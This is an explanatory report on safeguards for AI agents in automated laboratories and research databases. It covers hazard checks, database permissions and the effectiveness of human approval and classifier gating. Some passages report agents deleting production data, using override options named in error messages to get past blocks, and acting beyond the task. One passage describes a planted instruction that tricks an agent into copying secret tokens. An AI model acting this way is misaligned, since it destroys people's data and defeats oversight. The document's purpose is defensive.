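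In biology, one hazard check takes place outside the laboratory, because an agent that designs a gene usually has to order the DNA from a supplier. Many suppliers check who the customer is, compare the ordered sequence with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and refer doubtful orders to a specialist. A fault in the laboratory's own software can't switch this check off, and the supplier doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of its purpose.

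Screening can miss an order that someone has split between suppliers, or a new design that works like a known toxin but has a different sequence. A laboratory with its own DNA synthesiser may not need a supplier. Agents make screening harder because their orders come from a legitimate customer's account. The supplier can verify the laboratory, but not whether anyone there approved the order.

Governments have relied more on funding conditions and guidance than on a general legal duty to screen. A 2024 US framework was to require federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 an executive order gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace it, but the deadline passed without a new version. Britain's October 2024 guidance is voluntary. A laboratory that relies on this check should therefore ask its supplier what it screens.

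### Safe-SDL: limits on the state of the laboratory

*Safe-SDL*, which a group of Chinese universities and institutes published in February 2026, combines operational and hazard checks in a three-part framework. It starts from what it calls the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap", the difference between a command that is correct as text and one that is safe to carry out.

The first is an *operational design domain*, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself. In a laboratory, it is the set of states in which the agent may operate:

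C = {x : cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i}

Here *x* describes the whole laboratory, including temperatures, pressures, robot positions and the materials in each vessel. Each cᵢ is one limit, written in the same way as the constraint in a scoped objective. It applies to what the equipment is doing as well as to the settings the agent requested. A limit can cap a temperature, exclude incompatible chemicals or keep a robot arm out of an area.

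A *control barrier function* keeps the laboratory inside the safe region while an experiment runs. It is a function h(x) that measures the remaining margin, so the state is safe as long as h(x) is at least zero. For the heated plate, h is 85 − T, where T is the temperature. The controller may carry out a command *u* only if

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which the margin changes on its own, for instance because the reaction gives off heat. The second is the effect of the command, such as more power to the heater. Their sum is the margin's total rate of change. The last term, α(h(x)), sets how fast the margin may shrink, and it falls to zero as the margin does. So the margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly near the limit.

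If α(h) is 0.1 × h per minute, the rule for the plate becomes

rate of heating ≤ 0.1 × (85 − T)

At 45 °C the plate may heat by at most 4 °C per minute, at 75 °C by at most 1 °C per minute, and at 85 °C not at all. If the agent requests 6 °C per minute at 45 °C, the controller applies the closest permitted rate, 4 °C per minute. A range check would accept a target of 80 °C but couldn't prevent the plate from heating too fast and overshooting.

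The guarantee requires that, in every safe state, some available command satisfies the inequality. Suppose that at 80 °C, where the rule allows a rise of 0.5 °C per minute, the reaction heats the mixture by 2 °C per minute and the cooler can lower the temperature by only 1 °C per minute. The temperature will then rise by 1 °C per minute even with the heater off, and no command satisfies the rule. To meet the requirement, the laboratory needs to know in advance how much heat the reaction can produce, which it may not know for a new reaction. SafeOpt has a similar weakness.

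The third part, a *transaction protocol* called CRUTD, treats each physical operation like a database transaction, which either completes or has no effect. *Safe-SDL* illustrates it with an agent that wants to add all of a catalyst at once:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Create | The agent submits the request, and the system logs it with the agent's reasons |
| Read | The system reserves the equipment and records the sensor readings |
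| Undergo | A simulation of the laboratory predicts that the temperature will spike to 300 °C |
| Test | The predicted state is outside the safe region, so the system rejects the request |
| Do | After the agent changes its plan to add the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the new plan passes, the equipment carries it out |

A final step checks whether the result matches the prediction, but it can only check what the instruments measure. *Safe-SDL* retells a case in which an automated synthesis made an unwanted by-product with the same mass as its target. The mass spectrometer couldn't distinguish them, so the system went on to the next reaction with the wrong material. The remedy was to add a different kind of measurement.

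The framework is largely a proposal. The paper cites benchmarks in which language models made safety mistakes. These are a good argument for some outside check, but they don't test this one. The paper also describes existing systems, including Osprey and a laboratory operating system called UniLabOS, as examples of its principles. It presents the catalyst case as a documented intervention, but the description doesn't identify the reaction. None of this evidence measures how many dangerous commands the three parts would stop together, or how many safe ones they would reject.

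*Safe-SDL* argues that no single failure can cause physical harm, because a command has to pass several independent layers of checks. These layers may be less independent than they appear. Suppose two checks each miss one dangerous command in ten. If their errors were independent, only one in 100 would get past both. But if both checks read the same inventory, and it names the wrong chemical for one dangerous command in 20, at least one in 20 will get past both. A laboratory gains more from a second check that uses different information, such as a pressure sensor's reading, than from one that repeats the first calculation.

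The paper also suggests giving a system more autonomy after it has run without incident, typically for hundreds of operations. Such a record is weak evidence about rare accidents, because a system with a 1% chance of an incident in each operation would still complete 300 in a row without one about 5% of the time.

### Stopping without causing an accident

Unlike a database transaction, a chemical reaction usually can't be undone. If the simulation rejects a plan, nothing physical has happened yet. But if something goes wrong halfway through adding a catalyst, the system can't take the catalyst out. It has to bring the mixture to a condition in which it can be left, which engineers call a *safe state*.

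Cutting the power is often the wrong way to get there. It stops the heater, but it may also stop the stirrer and the cooling while the reaction continues to produce heat. An invented example shows how much this can matter. A mixture at 80 °C contains one mole of unreacted reagent per litre, the reaction releases 200 kJ per mole, and warming a litre by one degree takes 2 kJ. If no heat escapes, the temperature will rise by

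(1 × 200) / 2 = 100 °C

and reach 180 °C with the heater off. The interlock in the earlier table would have worked as designed, and the vial could still burst.

If the equipment adds the reagent slowly, so that only a tenth of that amount is waiting to react at any moment, the same calculation gives a rise of 10 °C. Closing the feed then stops most of the heating. The drop-by-drop plan in the catalyst case has the same advantage, as long as the reaction keeps pace with the feed. Cooling the mixture too much can remove this advantage, because unreacted reagent builds up and may react all at once when the mixture warms.

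The right way to stop also differs between machines.

| Equipment | What a power cut can do | A better safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor with a heat-producing mixture | Stop the stirring and cooling | Feed closed and heater off, with stirring and cooling on backup power |
| Ion trap | Release every ion | No new operations, with the trapping field still on |
| Robot arm holding an open vial | Loosen the gripper | Vial in a rack, arm clear of people and equipment |

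An emergency button that protects people from a moving robot arm must stop the arm immediately, even if that ruins the experiment. It should not also switch off a reactor's cooling, so a laboratory may need separate stops for separate hazards.

A laboratory therefore has to define the safe state for each stage of a protocol before running it. The definition should specify which devices stop and which continue, how long the mixture can wait, which readings would show that it is stable, and who has to come if it isn't. A fixed program should carry out the shutdown, because the model may be unavailable or may have caused the problem. The laboratory also needs to test the shutdown using harmless liquids, both with and without a network connection.

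Some processes are too fast for any of these checks. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of a heating technique that exceeds 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, so a person has no time to react. Protection then has to come from the equipment, such as a limit on the total energy available or a disc that bursts to relieve pressure without an electronic signal. Working with small quantities also helps, because the limit of 0.2 mL per well restricts how much heat one bad mixture can release, even if every other check fails.

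## Permissions for scientific databases and records

An agent without access to instruments can still do lasting harm by altering the data they have produced. Database software prevents this with a well-tested method. It checks every request against a list of permissions and rejects any request that exceeds them, regardless of the model's reasoning about its task.

### Accounts, roles and tokens

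An *account* identifies who is connecting to a database. A *role* is a named set of rights, such as reading one table or adding rows to another, that an administrator can give to one or more accounts. A *token* is a password that a program sends with its requests, and its creator chooses which rights it carries.

When a request arrives, the server checks that the token is valid and that its rights cover the action. It has no record of why the token was created, so Railway's server accepted a deletion request made with a token that PocketOS had created for managing web domains.

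*Least privilege* is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its current task requires. Applying it to a token means limiting both where the token works and what it can do there. Abdelwahab explains that Railway offers tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and that a project token can be confined to one environment, such as staging. These three differ in where they work, so by his description a project token made for managing domains might still have been able to delete that project's database. Railway's fourth option, for outside applications, lets the user grant individual permissions.

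Supabase, a database hosting service, lets agents connect through a web address that can include two settings to limit their access. One confines the agent to a single project, and the other runs its queries as a database user that cannot write. Supabase recommends both, and its dashboard fills them in. But both are optional, and someone who enters the address without them gives the agent write access to every project in the organisation.

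### An agent that can propose changes but not make them

In an invented example, a laboratory tests how strongly various compounds block an enzyme. An agent analyses the results of this assay and suggests corrections where a reading looks wrong. It may read two approved tables and write only to a staging area, which here means a table of proposed changes in the same database. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, the administrator would type:

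```sql
CREATE ROLE assay_agent LOGIN;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA assay, staging TO assay_agent;
GRANT SELECT ON assay.plates, assay.results TO assay_agent;
GRANT SELECT, INSERT ON staging.proposals TO assay_agent;
```

| Line | What it allows | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent has its own account | Logs that attribute the agent's actions to a scientist |
| 2 | The agent can use two sections of the database | Use of other sections, such as one for patients' details |
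| 3 | The agent can read plates and results | Changing or deleting a result, and reading any table not named |
| 4 | The agent can add proposals and reread them | Editing or deleting a proposal after submission |

A person, or a fixed program with its own account, then reviews the proposals and promotes the good ones to the permanent record:

```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO assay.corrections
       (result_id, new_value, reason, proposed_by, approved_by)
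SELECT result_id, new_value, reason, 'assay_agent', current_user
FROM   staging.proposals
WHERE  proposal_id IN (101, 102, 105);
COMMIT;
```

`BEGIN` opens a transaction, whose changes take effect together at `COMMIT`. Before then, the reviewer can check that the database reports exactly three new rows, and cancel the transaction if not. The original readings stay in the results table, with the corrections stored separately.

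The command lists proposals by number so that it promotes only those the reviewer has read. If it promoted every waiting proposal, any that the agent added after the reviewer had finished reading would enter the record unread. The agent can't edit what it has submitted, so rows 101, 102 and 105 are exactly what the reviewer saw.

Even with these permissions, the proposals can be wrong. A fixed program can reject a negative concentration, but it can't determine whether a surprising reading is an error or a discovery. The permissions also restrict only the agent's own account. If the agent finds the reviewer's password in a script and logs in with it, it gets the reviewer's permissions, so the laboratory has to keep other credentials off the agent's machine. PostgreSQL lets administrators grant rights to every account at once, and the agent would have those too. The simplest test is to log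 in as the agent and try the forbidden commands.

### When the agent is wrong about where it is

PocketOS's agent may have believed that its deletion would affect only staging. Some controls still work when an agent makes that mistake.

| Control | If the agent takes production for staging |
|---|---|
| Written rule to leave production alone | Fails, because the agent believes it is obeying |
| Separate systems with separate credentials | Works if the agent has no credentials that can change production |
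| Role with no right to delete | Works, because the database rejects the deletion |
| Short-lived credential | Fails if the credential is still valid |
| Transaction | Fails if the agent itself commits the change |
| Delayed deletion | Works if someone notices in time |
| Backup that the agent can't reach | Works, except for data added since the last copy |
| Append-only log | Doesn't prevent the loss, but helps people reconstruct it |

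Short-lived credentials reduce a different risk, that an agent will find and use an old token. A token that expires after an hour will not work for an agent that finds it in a file a week later. Expiry does little to stop an agent that already holds a valid token, because a deletion can take only seconds. Long campaigns also need renewals, and if the harness renews a credential automatically, the agent has permanent access in practice.

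A transaction is more useful if a fixed program controls the commit. Suppose a task should change at most 20 rows and the agent's command changes 4,000. The program can count the rows and cancel the transaction before anything becomes permanent.

In an *append-only log*, programs can add entries but can't alter or remove them. The database should write the log itself, so that the agent's account needs no access to it. To make tampering visible, each entry can include a fingerprint that depends on the one before:

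hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here *eₙ* is the *n*-th entry, *hₙ* is its fingerprint, and *H* is a function that gives a completely different result if its input changes even slightly. Anyone who alters an old entry would have to recalculate every later fingerprint, and the last one would no longer match a copy kept elsewhere. The method can't detect an entry that was false when the system wrote it.

### What the providers changed after their losses

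Replit no longer lets its agent modify a production database. The agent can read live data through a *read replica*, a separate copy that accepts no changes. But the agent can still affect production indirectly, because when a customer publishes a new version of an application, Replit applies any structural changes in the development database to production, including deleted columns. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the customer's approval, so the safety of the live data then depends on the customer reading the warning.

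The development and production databases also share a variable name, `DATABASE_URL`, which points to a different database depending on where the code runs. In the forum thread *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, a user complains that the agent misjudged which database was receiving data, even though the project's notes explained the setup. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that written notes are a poor substitute for keeping the databases separate.

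Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) records that the company extended its 48-hour deletion delay to requests made by programs. According to Abdelwahab, Railway now delays the deletion of backups too. It also offers agents a connection with short-lived tokens, a fixed set of tools, and access only to the projects the user selects. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, or bypass the connection if it finds a broader token, so Abdelwahab's claim that an agent can't "go rogue" through this connection is too strong.

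The delay covers the deletion of a storage volume, but a command that empties a table inside the volume takes effect at once. Forty-eight hours may also be too short for a laboratory that closes on Friday evening. People can mistake a delayed deletion for a failed one. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway customer, meirelon, saw deleted volumes still on the list and kept repeating the command. An agent might do the same, or look for a more forceful command, so the system should show that the deletion is scheduled.

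Prisma concentrated on the commands themselves. When older database tools blocked a destructive command, the error message often named the option that would override the block, and Madden says agents used it. Prisma 8 has no command for resetting a database. Each *migration*, a script that changes a database's structure, specifies which version of that structure it starts from and can run only on that version.

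Madden presents this as protection against connecting to the wrong database. It should work when the two databases are at different versions, but a staging copy often matches production exactly, and then the migration would run on either. He concedes that no tool can stop a program that holds the database's credentials from connecting directly. To address this, Prisma plans a remote service that would make a backup and run the migration itself, so that neither the developer nor the agent needs permission to change production.

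Recovery services have time limits as well. Replit's *Data recovery* gives customers on its Core plan seven days of history for a production database. Restoring an old copy replaces the current data, and Replit warns that customers need its support staff to get that data back. A laboratory would do better to restore the old copy beside the current one and compare them, so that current measurements stay available while it recovers older ones.

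### Data that nobody can measure again

PocketOS's customers could reconstruct bookings from payment records, but a laboratory often has no second source for its data, because the assay used up the sample or the patient has since had treatment. Unnoticed changes are harder to repair than deletions. If an agent converts units wrongly for three weeks and the system keeps seven days of history, every version still available contains the error.

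Laboratories can make raw data read-only for everyone, including senior staff, and store calculated values separately, so that they can repair a bad analysis by recalculating. Recalculation also requires *provenance*, the record of where each value came from: the sample, the instrument and its calibration, the code, and any later correction. For a value that an agent produced, the record should include the model version, the harness, the tool call and the rows the agent read. Without these details, a laboratory that discovers a fault in one model version can't tell which values to recalculate.

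Title 21, Part 11 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR Part 11) sets the Food and Drug Administration's conditions for relying on electronic records, such as those from drug manufacturing and clinical trials. It requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that show when an operator created, modified or deleted a record. A change must not obscure the earlier entry, and each electronic signature must belong to one person.

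If an agent worked under a scientist's login, the audit trail would therefore record the scientist as the author of the agent's changes. An agent also can't sign for the person responsible. The corrections table in the assay example keeps the earlier entry but not the time of each change, which the database could add automatically. Most academic records fall outside Part 11, but its audit-trail rules are a sensible model for any laboratory that lets an agent propose corrections.

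### Reading can cause harm too

Part 11's audit trail covers creating, modifying and deleting records, but not reading them, so it might not show that an agent had opened a reserved test set. In the assay example, the safest protection is to leave the reserved table out of the third line. If the agent needs sensitive data, the laboratory has to log reads separately.

Every row that an agent reads enters the model's context, so if an outside company runs the model, that company receives the data. This can breach the rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which restricts much human genomic data to approved users. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) states that entering such data into a public AI tool violates the agreement those users accept. They may train generative models on the data if NIH has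 approved that use, but they may share the models only with collaborators who are also approved, and may not keep them after the project ends. A database role can't express these conditions, so a query the database allows may still break the agreement.

Broad read access is riskier when an attacker can plant instructions in the data an agent reads. The programmer Simon Willison describes how a support message in a Supabase database could trick an agent into copying secret tokens from a private table into one that the attacker can see. Read-only access prevents this copying, but an agent that can also send email or fetch web pages could still leak the tokens that way.

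Summaries can reveal individual records as well. Suppose an agent may request only averages. The average measurement for 100 patients is 5.00, and for the same group without one patient it is 4.98. The missing patient's value is

100 × 5.00 − 99 × 4.98 = 6.98

An agent can run thousands of such queries without intending to identify anyone. Limits on reading therefore have to apply to the queries as a set, for example by restricting how much the groups they cover can overlap.

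Agreeing on access rules doesn't guarantee that the controls work. FedTech's *Why Agencies Handling Genomic Data Need Identity-Focused Access Governance* (2026) reports that a government audit found significant security gaps in All of Us, a large NIH research programme. NIH accepted the audit's recommendations, which include technical barriers to downloading individual participants' data.

NIH (2025) has also proposed requiring controlled access for more kinds of human data, including protein measurements and images of the face or head. Repositories would have to verify each applicant's identity and review each request in advance; registration alone would not be enough. The medical informatics association AMIA (2026) objects that prescriptive security standards could burden poorly funded institutions, and asks NIH to support AI development inside controlled environments. According to Harvard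 Medical School, NIH was still considering the proposal in November 2026.

### Graded access to hazardous biological data

Data about pathogens can be dangerous even when it doesn't identify anyone. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for newly created data, based on what an AI model could learn from it.

| Level | Typical data | Main condition for access |
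|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None |
| 1 | Genomes and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species | Verified identity |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or evade immunity | Approval of the particular use |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Screening in advance |

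Some evidence suggests that withholding data limits what models can do. Developers left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, and it did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. When some of Bloomfield's team trained it further on those viruses, its predictions improved. Anyone who has the data can therefore undo the omission. The scheme's levels are less certain. The team calls them hypotheses because a model might learn from sequences alone what the scheme assumes requires laboratory measurements.

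At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work in a *trusted research environment*, sending their code to the data and receiving only checked results. This would suit agents, because the raw data need not enter the context of a model that runs outside the environment. Other controls assume a human user. Level 3 includes recognising people by how they type, and level 4 adds facial recognition, but neither shows whether an agent is doing only what its user approved.

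A separate proposal, NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), would apply graded access to the tools that use such data. Controls on physical materials are also tightening. The United States has a new national policy on DNA screening, and Harvard Medical School lists 13 July 2027 as the date by which federally funded laboratories must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow the policy.

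The main objection is delay. Bloomfield and colleagues themselves report that NIH committees can take months over requests for genomic data, and that scientists have found some decisions arbitrary and hard to appeal. They want guaranteed deadlines, an independent appeal and no restrictions on most data. Jassi Pannu, a co-author, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access but nobody should post the data where downloads can't be traced (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026).

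Delay would matter most in an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) notes that scientists shared the first genome of the virus on 10 January 2020, and that vaccine developers were choosing candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Studies of how the virus enters human cells began within weeks and might have fallen under level 3 or 4.

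*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting expert panels lift restrictions during an outbreak. But in January 2020, a panel would have had to decide before anyone knew how far the COVID-19 virus would spread. A rule that opened the data automatically at the first sign of an outbreak would be faster, but it would release the most sensitive data before much was known about the virus.

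## Which actions need human approval, and how well approval works

Gates and database permissions cover only the decisions that someone has written a rule for. The rest go to a person through an *approval step*, where the agent must wait for a human decision. The evidence on how well people make these decisions comes from coding, office tasks and medicine. It probably applies to laboratories too, because the main weakness is people's limited attention.

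### Every action, a plan, or only the exceptions

| Arrangement | What the person sees | When the agent waits | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | One command at a time | Before each tool call | A bad step among hundreds of harmless ones, or harm that several steps cause together |
| Approval of a plan with its limits | The goal, materials, ranges, budget and stopping rule | Once at the start, and again if the plan changes | A danger that nobody noticed in the plan, or a limit that no program enforces |
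| Approval of exceptions only | An unusual action and the reason for flagging it | When a rule, a classifier or the agent raises a question | Anything that nobody flags |

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most of the 15 products it examined ask for approval of one command or call at a time. This gives the reviewer the least context. A request for a second addition to a well, for example, looks as harmless as the first because it doesn't show that the well is nearly full.

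A person who approves a plan reads it once, before getting tired, and can see what the steps are for. A laboratory in Toronto has run a campaign on one such approval. Approval is of little use if the agent can depart from the plan, so any change to the materials, ranges or budget should cancel the approval.

Requiring approval only for exceptions saves the most time. Under Cong's rule, for example, anything the protocol doesn't state needs approval. The agent can also raise exceptions itself. In tests, agents that asked a question overstepped their limits less often, but nobody has shown that asking was the reason.

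Products often combine these arrangements. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks the user before taking actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch it on sensitive sites, and refuses some high-risk tasks. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports that many other agents run from start to finish and then let the user inspect the result. That can work for a draft document, but a laboratory agent will already have used up the reagents by the time anyone checks.

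### A rule for sorting actions

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common design in which the system first blocks any action on a list of dangerous ones, then allows low-risk actions, and sends the rest to a person. The system sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do.

In software, reversibility does much of the sorting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls were irreversible. Almost every physical step in a laboratory is irreversible, so a rule based on reversibility alone would send nearly everything to a person. The rule also has to consider hazard, novelty and cost:

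- An action needs its own approval if a foreseeable failure could injure someone, or if nobody can undo it and it is also new to the laboratory or costly to get wrong.
- An action that nobody can undo, but that is safe, familiar and cheap, can run under an approved plan.
- A safe action that someone can undo can run automatically, with a log.
- The agent may never remove a safeguard or destroy original data, whoever clicks "approve".

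| Action | Can be undone | Hazardous | New | Costly | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read approved assay results | Yes | No | No | No | Automatic |
| Add a proposed correction to a staging table | Yes | No | No | No | Automatic |
| Dispense 0.15 mL of a listed oxidant | No | No | No | No | Approved plan |
| Heat 0.2 mL wells as in earlier runs | No | No | No | No | Approved plan |
| Use the last of a patient's sample | No | No | No | Yes | Own approval |
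| Move a correction into the permanent record | Not once others rely on it | No | No | Yes | Own approval |
| Upload unpublished results to a public site | No | No | Yes | Yes | Own approval |
| Mix two reagents with no record of the pair | No | Unknown | Yes | No | Own approval |
| Scale a reaction up from 0.2 mL to 200 mL | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Own approval |
| Delete raw data | No | No | No | Yes | Never |
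| Disable a heater's cut-off | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Never |

An action has to be treated as new, irreversible or hazardous when it is unknown whether it is. The agent shouldn't make these judgments, because it would then decide for itself when to ask for approval. A fixed program can check the laboratory's records to see whether an action is new and a list of tools to see whether it can be undone, but a chemist has to assess the hazard when the laboratory writes the plan.

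Hazard is enough by itself to require approval, even for an action that someone can undo. One group of tool calls in Anthropic's sample involved moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals. A person can put a bottle back where it was, but sodium reacts violently with water, so the move itself is dangerous. (Anthropic couldn't tell whether these particular calls were real or simulated.)

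### The time that review takes

Suppose, in an invented campaign, that the agent makes 400 tool calls and a person spends 30 seconds on each:

400 × 30 s = 12,000 s = 3 hours 20 minutes

If only 12 of the calls are consequential and the person spends five minutes on each, the review takes

12 × 5 min = 60 min = 1 hour

The second reviewer spends less than a third of the time overall, but ten times as long on each consequential call. This saving depends on sorting the calls correctly, because a dangerous call among the other 388 would get no human review.

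If the 12 approval requests arrive evenly over 24 hours and the reviewer sleeps for eight hours, about four will wait until morning, perhaps with a half-finished mixture on the heater. Before the run starts, the agent should therefore request every approval it can foresee needing. The protocol also needs a safe place to pause before each remaining request.

### How often people catch a bad request

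Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The second report, from August, also says that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This suggests that people engage more with plans than with commands, though they may reject a plan just because they want a different design.

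The August report also describes a better test. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job, and partway through each session it replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the request came early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer would, and Anthropic published the result to justify a change to its product. Both facts are reasons to doubt that 13.6% applies elsewhere. They don't easily explain the decline over a session, because the testers had just as little at stake at the start.

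Many users stop approving actions altogether. In Anthropic's February data, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and intervening. This is a reasonable way to supervise work on software, which people can test and restore, but a chemist who interrupts after the liquid handler has dispensed the wrong reagent is too late to prevent the error.

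Skipping approval causes problems in software too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had approved everything in advance in 80 of these, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information, such as a script's name but not what the script would do.

### Fatigue, deference and better requests

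*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to stop reading requests after seeing many of them. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. Longer breaks won't prevent automation bias, because rested reviewers can show it too.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a rating they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. So a laboratory can't rely on an approver's seniority alone to catch an agent's mistakes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*,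 a paper on medical education, adds that people defer more when an output is harder to check, as an unfamiliar synthesis is likely to be.

The usual reply is that fewer requests, with better information in each, would reduce both problems. The evidence for better information is stronger. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions proposed by an agent. Half of the actions broke a limit that the user had set. In one case, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file called report.csv. The recipient was allowed and the filename looked harmless, but the agent had built the file from raw invoice rows several steps earlier.

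| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The action, the user's limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving the volunteers the facts. Stating the consequence as well seems to have reduced harmful approvals further and saved some time, but with 20 people per version, the further reduction could be due to chance. Stating the consequence made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, and the volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either version. Real reviewers would see far fewer harmful requests than the volunteers did, and might look less carefully.

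For the oxidant search, "Run plate_7?" would be a poor approval request. A better one would state that the plate uses the last 0.6 mL in a bottle that another group has reserved, that the approved plan doesn't list this bottle, and that the wells will stay at 80 °C for six hours. It should also link to the inventory record. A fixed program should compile the request from the records, because an agent working to finish a task may describe its own action too favourably.

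The evidence for reducing the number of approval requests is mixed. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants who were asked about every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. A second group received about ten requests, because a model had already approved the harmless-looking actions, and blocked 53.9%. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, which cut the requests to an average of 10.9. Its blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than the first group's after statistical adjustment.

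The third group chose "ask me" for 114 of its 140 rules, so its members still had to make most decisions themselves. They approved 66.8% of the requests that went beyond the task, compared with 40.3% in the group that had to decide on every request. Writing the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment can't show this.

Yan's sessions lasted about 11 minutes, probably too short for anyone to tire, so they don't test the main argument for fewer requests, which is that reviewers get worse as they tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is reliable for the first 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. When this reviewer was sent every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer was sent only 64% of the actions. No human took part, and the benefit of sending fewer requests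 follows from the assumption about fatigue. Evidence from Anthropic's testers suggests that this assumption is realistic for long sessions. A laboratory should therefore cut the number of requests in long campaigns, but it shouldn't expect this to help if each request is still uninformative.

### Classifiers that approve in a person's place

Claude Code's auto mode allows or blocks actions using a *classifier*, a program that sorts items into categories, instead of asking the user. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that auto mode is now the default mode on every plan.

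*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a language model reviews some of an agent's actions. Actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project folder, go ahead without review. For everything else, the model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. The model first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, it reconsiders with written reasoning and may then allow it.

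| Version | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage makes the system more convenient but less safe, because it can only overturn blocks. It doesn't check the actions that the first stage passed by mistake. The 17% is based on 52 real actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

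Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the classifier had detected the danger but overestimated what the user had consented to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. The limits of a user's permission are also the hardest part of a laboratory's rules to write down.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independently tested auto mode with AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or permitted extent was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went too far. Of the 253 actions, 36.8% never reached the classifier, mostly because edits inside the project folder don't need review. Among the actions it did examine, the classifier missed 70.3% of those that went too far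 and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

These error rates come from different kinds of action.

| Test | Bad actions | Missed by auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic, earlier | Real overeager actions by its own agents | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | Overstepping after deliberately ambiguous requests | 81% |

Anthropic also improved the classifier between April and August, so the rates aren't directly comparable. They still suggest that a classifier is much better at recognising an obviously destructive command than at judging what a vague request allows. Laboratory requests are often vague, and the exemption for project files would also be risky in a laboratory, because the project folder may hold the plate layout or an instrument's temperature limits.

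Willison (2026), commenting on Anthropic's report under the same title, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that the classifier is better than constant approval prompts. But he notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about planted instructions. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice should also cover instruments that can overheat a mixture.

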